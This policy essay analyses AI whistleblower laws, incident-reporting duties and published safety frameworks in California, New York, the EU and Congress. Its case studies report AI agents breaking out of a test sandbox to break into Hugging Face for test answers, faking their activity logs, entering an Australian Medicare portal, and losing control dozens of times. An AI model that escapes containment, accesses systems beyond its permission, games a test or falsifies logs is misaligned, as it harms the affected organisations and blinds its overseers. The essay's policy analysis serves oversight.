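A draft report by Governor Newsom's experts seemed to recommend protecting reports of dangerous conduct only when the conduct violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They preferred the standard that already protects federal employees, who need only "reasonably believe" that they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

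Illinois has a similar standard for all employees in the state. New York does too, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. New York may therefore protect a tester whom California's general law would not, even without a whistleblower section in the RAISE Act.

### What the AI laws add

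| | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | State Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | In force since January 2026 |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies or the employer | In force |
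| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Authorities, including the AI Office | Covers AI Act breaches from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious danger, or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company with authority to act | Pending in Congress |

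SB 53 partly fills the gap in Section 1102.5, since an employee may report a catastrophic danger even if no law forbids it. But the danger must meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only certain kinds of event. The Institute for Law & AI objected to a similar definition in an early draft, giving the example of a tester who finds that a model gives expert guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. Her report would probably fall outside the definition, however many people might die, because conventional explosives are not among the weapons listed.

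The draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which the institute called close to ideal. The final act is much narrower. Even an engineer at the company who finds the same danger has to rely on general law if her job does not include assessing or managing risk.

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. The incident was serious, but she might have struggled to show that the risk met SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

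The EU's protection also depends on a breach of law, but a company that ignores a grave danger has probably broken the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. The main limitation is geographical, since a researcher in San Francisco on an American contract is unlikely to benefit even if the model she works on is sold in Europe.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover the whole United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It has no compute threshold or revenue line, and it protects employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting:

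- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security; or
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the bill, an employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if there was no final decision within 180 days, sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill therefore addresses both complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter, and the Institute for Law & AI judges it favorably.

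Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress had not finished that bill as of December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

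The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from the House, contains its own whistleblower protections. Its drafters split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What happens to a report

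Protecting the tester does not ensure that anyone will read her report, understand it and act on it. The federal bill creates no office to receive such reports. Bullock and Arnold expect that, by default, an agency will have no clear procedure for assessing sensitive technical information or passing it to the people who need it. They recommend a secure government hotline or office, which would also reassure companies that their secrets were safe. They add that such a channel would have option value, because nobody yet knows which dangers employees will report.

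The European system is further along. Ganz and Koch, who both advised the EU AI Office on its reporting channel, describe the channel as the world's first to specialize in AI. The Whistleblowing Directive requires a response to each report within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch want similar deadlines elsewhere, along with technical experts at every agency that receives reports about AI. They argue that without deadlines, employees tend to assume nothing will happen and stay silent.

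Reviewing whistleblower tips can become a large task. The SEC's whistleblower program received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics say it has only 30 to 50 people to sift them, which works out to roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An office for frontier AI would receive far fewer tips, since only a few companies train such models, but each could take much longer to check.

### Evidence from other industries

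AI whistleblowing is too new to have a useful track record, so the evidence comes from other fields. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each, mainly reading interviews and press reports, and give ranges where the sources were unclear.

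Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, and 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers suffered career damage. At least 87% had some moral motive. Half first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. In 40% to 83% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. That range is wide because Beri and Baker often could not tell what had made people hesitate.

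These figures cannot show how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation in general. The lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower exposed wrongdoing, so they would omit employees whose managers listened and quietly fixed the problem, as well as those who were too frightened to speak. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

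The evidence on corporate fraud is more extensive. Ganz and Koch cite a 2018 law review article for the claim that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose 16.5%. The SEC's whistleblower program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Both figures suggest that insiders are a valuable source of information, but they don't show how many would have stayed silent without legal protection, which a legislature needs to know.

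The SEC's record is also a poor guide to the AI laws because the SEC pays for information. It gives successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the experiments conflict on whether money weakens moral motives. Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, possibly at a higher rate than the SEC's, but the federal bill offers none.

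Adding whistleblower rewards to SB 53 might achieve little. A 30% share of the law's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which would not make up for losing even one year's pay at a company like Anthropic. The median engineer there earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures in Ganz and Koch's guide.

### The balance if AI risk is negligible

If frontier AI turns out to pose no serious danger, whistleblower protection would still have some drawbacks, most obviously weak lawsuits. Under the federal bill, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could therefore file a poorly supported safety complaint first, to make firing her riskier.

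Outsiders often can't tell a weak whistleblower claim from a strong one. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A rule that makes such disputes easier for employees to win will help some who don't deserve to win as well as some who do.

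The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley ended in dismissal. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, regardless of whether the complaint was true. A badly drafted law can therefore produce many disputes and little protection.

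Damages transfer money from the company to the employee, so they are not a cost to society as a whole. Society does lose the lawyers' fees, the managers' time and the cost of keeping unsuitable staff. Companies may also have to run internal reporting channels, which Connecticut's new law requires. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. Running such a channel might occupy a few people at a company with revenues above $500 million.

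If AI is not especially dangerous, whistleblower protections still help expose ordinary misconduct. AI companies can defraud investors, break export controls or mislead customers like any other business. Legal 500 gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company overstates its use of AI to attract buyers. Four-fifths of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample involved continuing wrongdoing, which typically lasted about three years, so earlier reports could have prevented a good deal of harm.

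Hypothetical figures illustrate how little a whistleblower law would have to achieve to justify its costs. If protection led to ten weak claims a year, each costing $500,000 in fees and staff time, society would lose $5 million a year. One report that ended a $10 million-a-year fraud 12 months early would save twice that amount.

A new law adds protection only for reports that existing law would not have protected, and existing law already covers much ordinary misconduct. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed AI companies who report securities fraud (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). Two other federal statutes protect employees of government contractors who report lawbreaking related to a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public health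 or safety. Both still apply after a November executive order on contractors' dealings with Congress, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). These two statutes may already cover an AI developer that sells to most federal agencies.

SB 53's whistleblower section is low-regret rather than no-regret. If catastrophic dangers are negligible, few of the reports it newly protects will be worth much, and it will have almost no side benefits. Its costs will also be small, because it covers few people at few companies, but there is no good reason to think the benefits would exceed them.

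The federal bill has a better claim to be no-regret. It would protect reports of any breach of federal law involving AI, at every employer in every state, including where general whistleblower law is weak. It would also protect someone who warned that a model was easy to steal, and theft would hurt the company even if the model were harmless. But the same breadth would bring more weak claims, and nobody has measured the benefits or the burden, so the evidence supports only "plausibly no-regret". The Institute for Law & AI claims only that such laws are "low-cost" and "innovation-friendly", which is easier to defend.

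### Wider coverage and the fear of leaks

Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want it to protect more people and cover more kinds of report. They object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who reported the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

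Some proposals would also cover outside evaluators, who may test a model before release without being paid by its developer. A developer can punish these evaluators by cutting off their access, and the bill would give them no remedy. Other proposals would protect employees who report breaches of state AI laws, and foreign employees who could lose their visas along with their jobs.

Whistleblower protections may also fail to cover equity, which makes up 44% to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to Ganz and Koch's guide. OpenAI threatened to take Kokotajlo's equity. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether a court would read the federal bill as covering equity, and they propose adding a sentence that explicitly makes taking it back a form of retaliation.

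They also want to ban restrictive agreements outright. The bill would let a whistleblower defeat a nondisclosure agreement in court, but an employee who is still deciding whether to speak may not know that. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. Under an existing rule, the SEC penalizes companies for imposing such agreements in finance, whether or not the agreements have silenced anyone, and in one case the penalty was $18 million.

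The argument for caution is that broad protections could expose trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring one of the rival's employees. Developers would have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosures could also show criminals or foreign governments how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets only if they do so in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, and only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals trade secrets to report a danger that breaks no law could therefore be sued.

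Most proposals for wider coverage would not make leaks much more likely. An outside evaluator who reports in confidence to a government office reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same. The risk of leaks depends mainly on who may receive the information, and advocates disagree about who that should be. In their guide, Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosures in the United States, where they say such protection has no precedent. In an analysis of the federal bill published the same month, Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

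As a compromise with companies worried about their secrets, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that the law could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, but only if employees made them to a designated government office or hotline. This would keep secrets safer than the federal bill, which protects reports to any member of Congress. It would also leave employees without another protected channel if the office was understaffed or a later government did not want to hear from them.

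Some of the proposed penalties would discourage retaliation more than wider coverage would. Gitau and colleagues want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, and prison terms of up to five years for managers in the worst cases. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, one violation could cost $200 million. Penalties on that scale would deter retaliation far better than double back pay, but they could also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a safety concern.

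## Incident reporting

An incident-reporting law requires the company to report, whereas whistleblower protection works only if an employee decides to speak. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that reports of real events could help settle disagreements about AI risk.

Both the cost of such a law and its usefulness depend mainly on which events count as incidents.

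### What a company has to report

Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of four events, according to the text in AGORA:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
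- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt as a result.

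Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before it became law. A 2025 press release on the California State Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks" and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report. Later amendments limited some categories to events that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

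The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its harm, but the harm can be much smaller. The definition covers a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A model that exposed thousands of medical records without injuring anyone might cause what counts as a serious incident in Europe but probably not in California.

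### When the clock starts

Suppose engineers at a large developer notice on March 1 that a model has falsified its activity logs, apparently to hide unauthorized computer use. SB 53 gives the company 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. But the engineers have only found false logs, and the company's lawyers still have to decide whether the model was deceiving anyone and whether its behavior demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. If the incident counts as discovered only once they have decided, the deadline could fall long after March 16.

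New York largely closes this gap because its 72-hour deadline also starts running once the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by not deciding whether one has.

The EU has a similar rule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline runs from when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and finds that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. California also lets companies amend their reports.

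All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission expects providers of high-risk systems to track and document relevant information continuously, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their own approach to identifying incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for monitoring.

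### What the government can do with a report

In California, the developer files its report through a secure portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A few sentences about the falsified logs would be enough. New York will require the same four items, according to IRMI, and has set up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services.

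The California office must review the report and may then share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report under the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must also send lawmakers an annual anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the summary may have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which one had an incident.

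SB 53's reporting section gives the office no power to demand the logs, inspect the test environment or order the company to stop. An official alarmed by the report could forward it and ask questions.

Large developers also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the provision that allows it to forward incident reports doesn't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict such sharing. They expect companies to use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, so the summaries may contain the most important warnings.

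### The balance if catastrophes are very unlikely

Even if frontier models never come close to causing a catastrophe, companies would need staff to watch for incidents and lawyers to classify them, and the state would need someone who could understand a technical report. If, hypothetically, ten developers each spent $400,000 a year and a state office spent $1 million, the total cost would be $5 million a year. In that case, the current American definition would yield few reports to learn from, so a reporting duty that narrow is at best low-regret.

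A broader duty would be more burdensome. A company risks a penalty for failing to report but usually none for reporting too much, so its lawyers would probably send in many doubtful cases. Each report would take up the time of engineers who might still be containing the problem. Reporting duties can also delay the fix. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that providers of high-risk systems must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

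But a broader duty also lets companies learn from each other's ordinary failures, which is useful even if no catastrophe ever occurs. If one developer reports that its agents escaped through a flaw in common software, others can fix the same flaw. Suppose the broader duty brings in 200 reports a year at $10,000 each, raising the total cost to $7 million. It would pay for itself if the lessons prevented one $10 million break-in a year. The broader duty is therefore easier to justify as a no-regret measure, even though it costs more than the narrow one.

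### Learning from near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. All 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread warnings about safety hazards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize pilots, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People have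 filed more than two million reports.

This is good evidence that people will report ordinary failures if doing so is safe and useful. It is weaker support for SB 53, which covers mostly actual harm and offers companies nothing in return for candor. An AI version would also lack some of aviation's advantages. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so NASA can easily hide who made a report, while an account of an unusual model might identify its developer. AI engineers also often could not describe their mistakes without revealing company secrets, as pilots can.

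Because reporting to the aviation system is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. Pilots have an extra reason to report when they fear a penalty, which skews the sample further. The system also works alongside mandatory accident reporting and independent crash investigators, and frontier AI has no established equivalent of those investigators.

### The delay in cyber-incident reporting

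The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022, shows what can go wrong with a broad mandate. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which operators and attacks the law covered, and the reporting duty could not begin until CISA had decided.

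CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organizations. The agency expected about 210,000 reports and a total cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years, or roughly $12,000 a report. Businesses complained that the definitions were too broad and that they already reported the same attacks to other agencies. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the definition of an incident was reportedly still unsettled four years after the act passed.

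California avoided this delay by defining "critical safety incident" in the statute, but officials can't easily change the definition if it turns out to be wrong. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that of "critical safety incident".

New York's definition is also in the statute, but the new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may be able to clarify what counts as deception, though it can't remove the requirement of death or injury. A reporting duty for frontier AI would be far cheaper than CIRCIA's because it would cover so few companies.

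### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models had done it. Saunders writes in *AIPolitics 25*, a newsletter summarizing news reports, that OpenAI took at least a week to realize its models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI called.

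California holds that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, so the categories that require injury did not apply, and only the deception category remained.

Whether the incident fits SB 53's deception category is less clear than some reports suggest. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore wrong to say that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the exclusion arguably didn't apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived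 OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

That evidence came after Snow's testimony and makes deception much easier to show. It is harder to decide whether an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe. Someone could reasonably argue either side, which is a serious weakness in a rule that companies have to apply to themselves within 15 days.

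New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event better and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It's unclear whether the Code applied, partly because one of the models was unreleased and the victim was an American company. The Commission couldn't have enforced it then, since its power to do so began only on August 2, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, as KQED reported.

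A duty to report the attack itself would probably not have revealed it sooner, because OpenAI went public well within 15 days of discovering its role. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. According to OpenAI's technical report, which CyberScoop summarized, the behavior behind the attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A report within 15 days of that discovery would have reached the state by mid-June, weeks before the attack. It would have helped only if OpenAI had recognized what it had detected and someone at the state office had understood the report and pressed the company to act.

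A stronger law might also have produced a fuller account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined the attack with OpenAI's permission, but covered only the period from June 26 to July 13. They agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. SB 53 would not have provided that information, since its short form covers neither.

### The Australian Medicare portal

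On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. California later alleged that OpenAI's agents had entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which would fit this case (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

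It is hard to find a law that clearly required OpenAI to report the access. SB 53 would have applied only if someone had been injured or the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Australia's data-breach law requires the organization that holds the personal information to notify, and here that was the government.

A mandate covering unauthorized access could have shortened part of the delay. OpenAI waited 10 to 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days. California's 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by at most 25 days, and not at all if OpenAI found out at the end of the month.

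Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, which took at least 44 days. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that period, but better monitoring might have.

The report would also have gone to the wrong government. SB 53 allows California to forward incident reports to state and federal bodies, but its list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments or the organization whose systems a model has entered. In this case, a duty to notify the victim would have been more useful than a report to California.

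### Proposals for a better duty

The two cases suggest that the American laws cover too few events and collect too little information about them. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They would also let an agency adjust the list as it learns which events matter, and give authorities power to investigate serious cases.

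To limit the reporting burden, they suggest quick reports only for the most severe events. Companies could cover many other incidents in periodic reports, combine similar ones, or send a short notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. They also want states to share reports with the federal government and, where appropriate, warn companies that have the same vulnerability. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

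In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring would address the long delay before discovery in the Medicare case, but it helps outsiders only if the developer must also report what it finds.

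On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for voluntarily disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). If OpenAI keeps that promise, a reporting mandate would add less. But Reuters also reports that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

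The hardest question is whether the government should be able to use a company's report against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, under California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has been transparent, that it notified the affected organizations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has yet tested the allegations.

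If these claims are true, voluntary disclosure has left out a good deal that the public needs to know. But other developers may conclude that admitting to an escape invites a lawsuit, and look less carefully for the next one. Aviation regulators address this fear by waiving penalties for honest mistakes, which would be hard to justify for a company that had ignored repeated warnings. CIRCIA's compromise would suit AI better, because it keeps the report out of court but lets the government prove the same facts from other evidence.

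## Published safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to make their safety frameworks and model reports public, whereas incident reports go to officials in confidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. For a company that already published good documents, the main change is that it can now be penalized for breaking its own commitments.

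### What the documents must contain

SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. Other topics include outside evaluators, protecting model weights from theft, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's controls.

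Suppose a developer's published framework classifies any model that could substantially help a beginner make a pathogen as high-risk. In it, the developer also promises not to release such a model until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. SB 53 requires neither commitment, and the developer could have set a higher threshold or promised only to consider outside testing. But once the promise is in the framework, releasing the model without the outside test breaks the law and can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

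The developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It seems a company could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification a few weeks later.

The model report is due at or before release. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic product information: the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and the company's website and contact details. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A "system card", the technical document that many companies already release with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

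Companies may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger security. They must, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies most of this. It requires detail, which makes a vague framework riskier, and a second violation can cost $3 million. The originally planned penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

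New York also requires large developers to pay a share of its new AI office's costs and to file a statement with the office every two years naming their main owners and contacts. A developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The filing requirement is closer to company registration than to licensing, because the statement's listed contents do not include evidence that the model is safe.

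The documents under the EU Code of Practice go much further than those under the state laws, which Winter and Bullock say require "quite limited" information by comparison. California asks a developer to describe how it protects its model weights, while the Code sets a minimum level of protection. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must at least defend against outside attackers other than states and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company.

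The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Evaluators may need a version with few safeguards to see the model's full capabilities. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Signatories must also assess harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

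Confidentiality makes this level of detail possible, because a company can tell a regulator things that would help a thief or a competitor if published. But outside researchers cannot check whether the regulator has judged the documents well. Winter and Bullock want companies to have both publication and confidential reporting duties. They think states can manage publication, but they would leave more sensitive reports to the federal government because, in their view, most states lack the capacity to store and use them.

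### How publication could change what companies do

When companies publish safety frameworks and model reports, academics, advocacy groups and rival companies can look for weak or broken commitments. This helps states that employ few AI specialists. A company that expects this scrutiny also has a reason to run a test properly before describing it.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The law firm ZwillGen advises that companies may have to update existing safety protocols and model cards because misleading disclosures can now lead to civil liability.

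They could already lead to liability under older laws. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. SB 53 therefore adds a more specific prohibition to a general one, so it adds less deterrence than it first appears to.

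Customers, investors and insurers might also compare companies and prefer the more careful ones. The findings in SB 53 call for "standardized" reporting, but its duties let each company define its own thresholds. If one developer calls a model high-risk when it helps a beginner and another does so only when it helps a trained biologist, the same test result can get different labels. Adjusting for this takes specialist knowledge that most customers lack.

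Finally, legislators can learn which safeguards companies use and turn the better ones into general requirements. This is the option value of publication.

### The first complaint

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put the model in that category, but the Midas Project could find no sign of the safeguards.

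OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to its safety report for the model, the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods.

Publication let outsiders compare the company's promise with its product and make a specific allegation within days. But they could not take the company to court, because only the Attorney General can enforce the act. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on other laws.

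The dispute also shows how SB 53 can reward unclear drafting. The good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not excuse the release if the Midas Project's reading is correct. But if the wording is ambiguous, the state would struggle to prove a violation. A company that wants to avoid trouble could respond by writing more clearly or more vaguely, and vague commitments are easier to keep.

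### What the duty costs

A reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and later abandoned gives a rough idea of the burden of publishing. The rule would have required reports to the government rather than publication, but the work of describing risks and tests is similar. Winter and Bullock described the rule's "total burden" as an occasional email from about five companies, but the department made its own estimate of the time involved.

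Under the proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to email the department each quarter if it planned within six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then send questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

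The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The average would be about 333 hours per company if there were 15, and 1,000 hours, or roughly half an employee's working year, if there were only the five that Winter and Bullock mention.

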